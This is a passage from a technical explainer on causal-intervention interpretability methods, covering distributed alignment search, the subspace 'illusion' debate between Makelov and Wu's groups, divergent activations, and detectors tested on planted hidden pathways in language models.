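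The objection is a sound criticism of the definition, and a similar problem arises in practice when choosing prompts. Suppose every prompt about a landmark in Paris is in French and every prompt about a landmark in Rome is in Italian. If the model answered from the language of the prompt and ignored the landmark, patching a site that carries the language would still give the outputs predicted for a landmark variable. The IIA could reach 100 per cent, and adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. The experimenter needs prompts that break the correlation, such as an Italian sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the two properties can't be varied separately, the result supports only the claim that the site carries one of them.

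## When the patched subspace is found by training

On *MIB*'s addition task, patching a part of Llama's activation found by training gave a higher IIA than patching the whole vector. Training can find variables that patching whole neurons or components would miss, but it can also find directions that produce the predicted outputs when patched, even though the model doesn't normally use them.

### Why a variable can occupy a direction

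The alignments described so far gave each variable its own group of neurons, but a variable can also be spread over many neurons, each of which may contribute to other variables. Such a variable corresponds to a direction in the activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons, or to a subspace, which contains all the combinations of several directions. Patching a direction changes how far the activation extends along it and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

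Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden neurons. The network computes "P and Q", with 1 for True and 0 for False:

$$h_1 = 0.94P - 0.34Q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34P + 0.94Q$$

It answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The weights turn the pair (P, Q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of P and Q. Turning the activation back by 20 degrees separates them again:

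$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = P, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = Q$$

Suppose P is False and Q is True in the recipient, and both are True in the donor. Giving the recipient the donor's P should change the answer to True.

| Run | $(h_1, h_2)$ | $(y_1, y_2)$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | 0.60 | False |
| Donor | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 1.88 | True |
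| Exchange $h_1$ | (0.60, 0.94) | (0.88, 0.68) | 1.54 | False |
| Exchange $y_1$, then turn back | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 1.88 | True |

For this pair of inputs, exchanging the neuron $h_1$ produces a state in which neither P nor Q has a proper value. This is the only one of the 16 ordered pairs on which the neuron exchange fails. Exchanging $y_1$ gives the predicted answer on all 16.

### Distributed alignment search

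Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds it by training. The procedure for one variable and one site is as follows.

1. Start with an arbitrary rotation $R$ of the activation space, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to the variable.
2. Run the network on a recipient and a donor, and rotate both activations.
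3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the recipient's rotated activation with the donor's.
4. Rotate the result back, write it into the recipient run and let the computation continue.
5. Use the causal model to work out the predicted output, and adjust $R$ so that the patched network gives this output a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for many pairs, then fix $R$ and measure the IIA on new pairs.

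Let $h_r$ and $h_d$ be the activations of the recipient and the donor, and let $M$ be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each exchanged coordinate and 0 for the others. The patched activation is

$$h^* = R^{-1}\big[(I - M)Rh_r + MRh_d\big].$$

If the variable has only one coordinate, which corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1, the formula reduces to

$$h^* = h_r + (v^\top h_d - v^\top h_r)\,v.$$

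Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(r,d)} \log p\big(C_{V \leftarrow V(d)}(r) \mid r, h^*\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the patched network gives to the causal model's prediction. The hypothesis behind the method, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states it, is that the transformed activation consists of one subspace for each variable and a remaining subspace that has no effect on behaviour.

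Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100 per cent in a small network that solved an equality task like the one with four shapes. They also reached it in a language model fine-tuned for the sentence-inference task from the 2020 BERT experiments. The variable there was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace found for this variable consisted of separate representations of the two words. Despite the perfect score, it held the information needed to compute the relation but not a representation of the relation itself.

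### The Alpaca study

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer "Yes" if the amount was within the range and "No" otherwise. Training also set the number of exchanged coordinates, which earlier work had fixed by hand.

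They compared four causal models. The first has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound, the second adds a variable for the upper bound, the third uses the midpoint of the range, and the fourth treats the whole range as a single variable. If the range is $3.00 to $8.00 and the amount is $2.00, the answer is "No". Setting the lower-bound variable to True should change the answer to "Yes", because $2.00 is still below the upper bound.

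| Causal model | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, or both bounds | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Midpoint, or range as one variable | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues concluded that it checks the bounds and that the other two hypotheses are inaccurate. The ranking is convincing, but the rejected hypotheses still scored 0.72, about halfway between the floor of 0.60 and the ceiling of 0.85. Some of that could come from information that the causal models share, and some from the flexibility of the search, since each rotation had 16.8 million trained parameters.

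The IIA sometimes exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the patch, since it can put the model in a better state. These results are also a reason for caution, because a patched model that outperforms the unpatched one may be computing the answer differently.

### How a search can find a direction the model doesn't use

The loss in DAS depends only on the final output, so training favors any direction that produces the predicted answer, however it does so. A subspace patch combines parts of two activations into a vector that the network may never produce on its own, whereas a whole-activation patch inserts a vector that the network computed in the donor run.

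Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. For a patch along a direction to work, the donor and the recipient have to differ along it, and a change along it has to affect the output. A direction that carries the variable meets both conditions. But so can the sum of two unrelated directions that each meet only one:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

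The activation varies with the input along the disconnected direction, but this variation doesn't affect later layers. Changes along the dormant direction would affect them, but the activation normally has the same value along that direction for every input. Patching along the sum of the two directions turns variation in the disconnected direction into a change in the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The neuron $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ holds the input value. If the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, their activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. These differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the recipient's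 activation.

| Patched part | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the diagonal direction makes the network output the donor's value, exactly as patching $h_3$ does. The direction involves only $h_1$ and $h_2$, but patching both of those neurons in full has no effect because $h_2$ stays at 0. Patching only the diagonal direction gives $h_2$ a nonzero value, which no input would do.

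The equal weights in $v$ maximise the patch's effect. If $v = \cos\alpha\,v_{\text{disconnected}} + \sin\alpha\,v_{\text{dormant}}$, the patch moves the activation along the dormant direction by $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ times the difference along the disconnected direction. This factor is largest at $\alpha = 45^\circ$, where it is one half. Training that maximises the effect therefore tends towards an equal mixture.

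### Evidence from GPT-2

A transformer's MLP layers have many disconnected directions. An MLP expands the residual-stream vector into a larger set of neurons, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ then maps the neurons' activations back to the original size. In GPT-2 small, it maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers. The null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations within it has no effect on the MLP's output. An experimenter can split any trained direction into a null-space part and a row-space part, of which only the row-space part affects the output.

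Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object identification task. The donor and recipient prompts differed only in the order of the names in the first sentence, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". Both prompts repeated "John" later, so the correct answer was always "Mary". In earlier research on this task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 used that signal and the prompt's text to find the other name. Patching only the position signal should therefore combine the donor's signal with the recipient's text and give the hybrid answer, "John", which is wrong for both prompts.

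The experimenters trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the MLP of layer 8, which had seemed to contribute little to the task. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in training. The first score in the table is the percentage fall in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A score above 100 per cent means that the model prefers "John" on average.

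| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the trained direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference for the right name, whereas patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its null-space part, even though that part can't influence anything by itself. In the residual stream, the trained direction, its row-space part and the whole vector all had large effects. That comparison is less exact because no part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later,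 so Makelov and colleagues used the directions that three of the name-reading heads ignore as a substitute for the null space.

Two other results support the direction in the residual stream. It closely resembled the direction to which the name-reading heads' attention was most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The heads known to write the position signal were the only components whose contributions along this direction differed between the two name orders.

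To test whether the MLP's learned weights mattered, Makelov and colleagues trained another direction in an MLP with random weights and added the effect of the patch to the real MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference more than the original one did, so a successful patch can't show that the MLP had learned to represent name position. Larger subspaces had the same problem. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62 per cent, but patching its null-space and row-space parts separately reduced it by only 17 per cent.

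They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The argument requires only that $W_{\text{out}}$ can produce the direction the later component reads, and that the MLP's neurons vary with the signal as it passes. The first condition holds because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank. For the second, measurements in GPT-2 small suggest that the MLP's nonlinear step preserves most of this variation.

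Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL with facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along trained directions in the MLPs often changed the answer to the donor's, while patching only the directions' row-space parts, or the whole MLP activation, had little effect. The paper also links the problem to ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for changing a fact by slightly editing an MLP's weights. In layers 20 to 35, intervening along a single direction closely matched the effect of these edits, and this also failed without the direction's null-space part. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

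### The reply and what remains disputed

Several of the researchers behind DAS rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They first object that the row-space test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the copying network, $h_3$ carries the value, but the part of its direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, whereas a successful patch should give 5.

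This figure depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, whereas a standard patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but in this network rescaling removes it. The output depends only on the activation along (0, 2, 1), so copying the donor's full value along that direction gives exactly 5. However, the misleading diagonal direction has the same row-space part after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal direction gives 2.6 and looks better than $h_3$. The test can't identify the right direction in this example with or without rescaling, so the objection still holds. The test can be more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs instead of one.

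They argue more broadly that the activations real inputs produce occupy only part of the activation space, and that there is no reason for that part to avoid the null space of later weights. A direction with a large null-space part is therefore normal in a network. The copying network can also be described in more than one way, just as $x - x + x$ copies $x by two routes. Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that if the three neurons are rotated, the diagonal direction takes over the role of $h_3$. They answer that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, although different components seem to do different jobs.

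The reply also disputes the size of the effect. The patch changed only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that was right 91.6 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall without any change in behaviour. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest. The actual change in probability was much larger. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent would reduce the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for one component, because several heads share the work of writing and reading the signal.

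The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Such a direction fits a trivial causal model that always returns the donor's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness because it used new names and a new template for testing. Wu and colleagues also question the evidence that the null-space part of the MLP direction separated the two name orders more clearly than the row-space part. An activation can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little effect on the output.

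When Wu and colleagues ran the name task themselves, they got nearly the same results, with an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. The signal appeared mainly in that layer's attention output, where the IIA was about 48 per cent. No single head scored above zero, so they concluded that the heads carry the signal jointly.

The two groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 small holds the name position. They disagree about whether the MLP direction is an artefact or a real but normally inactive causal structure, and about whether a result for a whole component should outweigh one for a subspace inside it. This disagreement matters less for what a patch demonstrates, because on either view the MLP direction's effect doesn't show that the model normally uses it to carry name position. The positions also moved closer together, since Atticus Geiger,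 who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the original paper's 2024 conference version.

### An unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction also permits curved, nonlinear maps, provided that the experimenter can reverse them after the exchange. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

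- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

These assumptions suggest how a map can make any algorithm fit. If every input produces a unique activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables. After the exchange, the inverse map can select an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

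The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so the paper also reports attempts to train one, using reversible neural networks of varying complexity. On the equality task, rotations gave a much lower IIA at the third layer of a small network than at earlier layers, which might suggest where the network uses its intermediate variables. With the nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer pointed to a location. The most complex map gave an IIA above 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

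Experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, tested an algorithm for the name task with one variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached a near-perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the model with the algorithm at every stage of training, before and after that point. The theorem does not cover the results from models that had not learned the task, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

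Training such a map doesn't always succeed. On the equality task, an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first input stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. In the name task, the trained map also failed when the test prompts contained only names absent from training. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read their order.

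The theorem doesn't cover linear maps. In Pythia, rotations approached a perfect IIA only after full training and followed the model's accuracy more closely than nonlinear maps did, so a high score with a rotation is more informative. But the IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even a rotation can partly learn the task. Restricting the search to linear maps also assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. If it doesn't, the experimenter may miss a real variable. Allowing more complex maps to find it makes false positives more likely. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks and recommend deciding case by case.

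Other papers on the choice of map don't resolve the difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks but had not confirmed a nonlinear causal variable in any pretrained large language model. This favours starting with linear maps. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into a direction that imitates the hypothesised variable. The risk grows with more flexible maps, and in one task the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable.

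### Controls for a trained subspace

The final test pairs should contain values and sentence templates not used in training. New pairs made from familiar words are not enough, as the failure on unseen names in Pythia shows. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues divided 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places equally between training and testing, and kept one of three templates for testing. When they trained on only two names, the directions worked much better on the training prompts than on new ones. Testing on unseen values and templates catches memorisation, but the misleading MLP direction passed this test because it responded to name order in general.

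Patching random subspaces of the same size measures how much of the score comes from exchanging that many coordinates. On average, a random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions contains a share $k/d$ of the squared difference between two activations. This control is therefore important for large subspaces but easy to beat with a single direction in 3,072 dimensions, since a random direction contains only about 0.03 per cent of the squared difference. Random subspaces are also not optimised, so the same search should be run somewhere it ought to fail. Wu and colleagues' Alpaca study ran it at the token before the first digit of the amount, where the model did not yet have the information needed to determine the answer.

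Repeating the search on an untrained network measures how well the search scores without any learned computation. If it scores as well there as on the trained model, as the complex maps did in Pythia, the score is not evidence about what training produced. Simpler methods can also score above chance on random networks, as they did in earlier studies that Sutter and colleagues cite, so experimenters should report both scores. Makelov and colleagues used a more specific version of this control, randomising only the component under test, the MLP.

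The experimenter should also patch the whole component. If patching a direction inside it changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, either the rest of the component normally cancels the direction's effect or the partial patch has opened a hidden pathway. This comparison is fair only if the two prompts differ only in the tested variable. Otherwise, patching the whole activation may fail because it also transfers other information, which could explain why it scored lower than patching a trained subspace on *MIB*'s addition task. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

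## Checking that the patched run uses the model's normal computation

A patch can produce the predicted answer through computation that the model never performs on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues built a copying network that illustrates this. Tests that use hybrid answers, control donors or IIA can all miss the problem, because they compare only outputs and the output matches the prediction. An experimenter has to examine the activations that the patch produces, at the patched site and in later layers, to detect the problem.

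### Activations that no ordinary input produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the range of activations that the model produces on ordinary inputs. Patching individual neurons easily causes divergence. Suppose the ordinary activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), with the donor at (1, 0) and the recipient at (0, 1). Copying the donor's first value into the recipient gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that these patches always stay inside the ordinary range only if every combination of the neurons' separate values also occurs on ordinary inputs. Two neurons that always rise and fall together don't meet this condition.

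Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods in Llama-based models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third is DAS, as used in the Alpaca study. Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the patched activations were further from the ordinary ones than a comparison set of ordinary activations was. They stress that this divergence doesn't make the methods, or the conclusions drawn from them, wrong.

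### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, a change within the null space of the weight matrix applied to the activation doesn't affect the matrix's output, however large the change is. But a claim about individual weights could still be wrong, because the products of those weights and the change can be nonzero even though they sum to zero.

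Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but can drive the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with a four-number activation and three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

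The network outputs "class A" if the three units sum to more than 0, and "class B" otherwise. The experimenter tries to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
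| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. The change comes from $u_1$ in B2, and $u_1$ also identifies one of the ordinary class A inputs. B1 works entirely through $u_3$, which is zero on every ordinary input, so its success is not evidence about how the network normally recognises class A. Both patched activations are 0.87 from the nearest ordinary one, so distance can't distinguish the two cases.

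Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a result by moving the patched activation to the nearest point between ordinary class A activations. For B1 that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0, so the patch no longer works. They take this failure to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But the patched B2 moves to the same point and also fails, although it used only $u_1$. Both fail because this network puts that point, the average of A1 and A2, in class B. The check can therefore reject a patch that worked through an ordinary unit.

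Some effects of divergence appear only in certain contexts. The paper extends the network with a third answer, C, whose score rises with a number supplied by the context. After the patch to B1, the network answers A until this number exceeds 0.75, then C. Without a patch, none of the four inputs gives C until the number exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number was below 0.75 would see a successful patch with no side effects. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Since nobody can test every context, they ask researchers to report how much divergence their interventions introduce and to repeat the interventions in different contexts.

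### Training patches to stay near ordinary activations

One way to reduce divergence is to include it in the training loss of DAS. Suppose a patch should leave the activation with the donor's value of one variable and the recipient's value of another. The experimenter collects ordinary activations from inputs that have exactly this combination and averages them. The result, $h_{CL}$, is the counterfactual latent vector. For the patched activation $h^*$, the counterfactual-latent loss is

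$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^* - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^*, h_{CL}).$$

The new loss term, $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$, is lowest when the patched activation has the same length and direction as the average. Training then minimises $\epsilon\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$.

In the Alpaca price task, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering IIA. The original dataset contained few inputs with the required combinations of values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a matching prompt for each patch.

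Another version uses only the subspaces assigned to variables and omits the usual DAS loss. On artificial data with ten classes, it lowered the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99 per cent in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on groups of classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, those with less divergence tended to transfer better ($R^2 = 0.73$).

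These results support using the loss to make alignments generalise. They don't show that it removes hidden pathways, because it penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden unit. The loss's target also has to be chosen carefully. In the network with three units, the average of the two class A activations would be a poor target, because the network assigns it to class B.

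### Reporting distance at the site

Some studies now report how far their interventions move activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging two separately fine-tuned versions of a model, follows both reporting requests. Its patches changed the activation by 1.5 to 3.6 per cent of its length at layer 3 and by 5.3 to 14.3 per cent at layer 25. The largest change was only 0.6 times the typical spread between prompts. The study notes that unchanged behaviour would not have ruled out a dormant change.

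*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that patched, steered and noised activations in Google's Gemma 3 all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. But 95 per cent of pairs of ordinary activations at these positions had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a patched activation could exceed 0.99 and still be unusual. The study's other argument is better. The interventions caused similar shifts at every position tested, but only those at one position changed the model's stated confidence. This is evidence against general disruption, though a hidden pathway starting at that position would give the same result.

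*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses site distance to warn about patches automatically. The software analyses reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It calculates each patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary activations vary little. If the distance and the effect on the score are both large, it labels the patch pernicious. If only the distance is large, it labels the patch harmless. A genuine transfer can also have a large effect, so the rule relies on distance to distinguish it from a false success.

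### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

Nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary language model depend on a hidden pathway, so a warning sign can't be tested against known cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known cases by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

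The experiments used two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The donor and recipient prompts differ only in the number or gender of the subject, and a patch succeeds if the model then gives the donor's answer a higher probability than the recipient's.

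Each planted unit reads the input $x$ of an MLP two or four layers after the patch, at the final token. It outputs

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u \cdot x - b),$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction and the threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model's ordinary decisions don't change. If a patch pushes the activation past the threshold, the unit shifts the logit difference between the two answers. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half used directions in which ordinary activations vary widely, so that a patch could activate them by overshooting. The other half used directions in which ordinary activations barely vary.

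| Kind of pathway | How it affects the answer | What a test could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units change the logits directly | Normally inactive units become active |
| Hijack | The signal drives one existing neuron | One neuron leaves its ordinary range |
| Distributed | The signal drives 64 existing neurons | Several neurons leave their ordinary ranges |
| In-range | The signal drives 128 neurons, each kept within its ordinary range | Only the combination of values is unusual |

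The experimenters can determine how much a patch's result depends on the planted pathways by repeating the patch with the pathways switched off. They call a patch a "wrong-mechanism success" if the model gives the donor's answer with the pathways on and the other answer with them off. They call it "pathway-dominated" if the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the answers. For example, if the donor's answer leads by 2 logits with the pathways on and by 0.5 with them off, the pathways supply 1.5 of the 2 logits, so the patch is pathway-dominated. It is not a wrong-mechanism success, because the donor's answer still leads with the pathways off.

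In total, they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. These included whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths and several versions of DAS.

### Why distance at the site fails

Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the warning sign is higher for a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than for a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. A perfect warning sign scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the warning sign tends to be higher for genuine successes.

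On the gender task, the distance to the nearest ordinary activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through neighbouring ordinary activations each scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and kinds of pathway. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones were. This may be because, as Liu and Chen suggest, a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger change.

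Treating the closest activations as the most suspicious would turn an AUROC of 0.21 into 0.79, but this reversal would not work reliably. On the agreement task in Pythia-6.9B, the two distances had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62, so the wrong-mechanism successes there were slightly further away. Without an answer key, an experimenter would not know which direction to use.

The comparison among successful patches is the one that matters, because nobody would cite a failed patch as evidence for a mechanism. For silent pathways on the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance detected pathway-dominated patches with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.38 among successful patches, and 0.67 to 0.76 when failed patches were included. A large overshoot may activate a planted pathway without producing the donor's answer, and distance is good at finding such cases.

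Distance measures also flag harmless changes. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set the threshold for each of three measures to catch 90 per cent of pernicious cases. At those thresholds, the measures wrongly flagged 93 to nearly 100 per cent of the harmless null-space changes.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a test that takes later computation into account. It isolates the part of a patched activation that lies outside the ordinary range and adds it to ordinary activations. If the output changes much for any of them, the test classifies the divergence as harmful. In the artificial network, the test reduced false alarms to 4 per cent. In the language models, its AUROC among successful patches ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway. Mahalanobis distance, the basis of Nadaf's warning, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

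### Measuring what the decision depends on

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether a patched decision survives when later neurons have to stay within their ordinary ranges.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer.
2. For each group, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end.
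3. Run the patch and note which answer wins and its logit difference, $L$.
4. Run the patch again, but clamp each later neuron to its range for the winning answer. A value above the range becomes the upper limit, and a value below it becomes the lower limit. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the results of the earlier clamps.
5. Measure the new logit difference, $L_{\text{clamp}}$, and divide the lost margin by the typical margin on ordinary prompts, $m$.

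$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{m}$$

For example, suppose the typical margin is 4 logits and the donor's answer leads by 5 after the patch. If clamping leaves that answer 1 logit behind, its lead has dropped by 6, so the score is 6/4, or 1.5. If the answer still leads by 4.8, the drop is 0.2 and the score is 0.05.

In the network with three units, $u_3$ is zero on both class A inputs, so clamping sets it to zero after the patch to B1, and the answer returns to B. After the patch to B2, $u_1$ is already within its ordinary range, and the answer stays A. The detector therefore distinguishes between two patched activations that are equally far from ordinary activations.

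The next table gives the AUROC among successful patches, across both tasks and all four models. "Visible" covers silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Test | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| The test by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC, clamping every later neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
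| HPC, with a projection first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways call for caution because Liu and Chen designed these pathways to have the symptom that HPC detects. For the silent kind, clamping the new units to zero is nearly the same operation as switching them off to create the answer key. They treat these cases as a sanity check. The averages also weight every configuration equally. When Liu and Chen ranked the scores within each configuration and pooled the patches, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task.

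In-range pathways are the harder test because no single neuron has an unusual value, so clamping often has nothing to remove. On the three larger models, the basic version had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.70. The last version in the table first moves each layer's activation to the surface fitted through its 30 nearest ordinary neighbours with the same answer, which can remove unusual combinations of values. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but it was still near chance on the gender task, at 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

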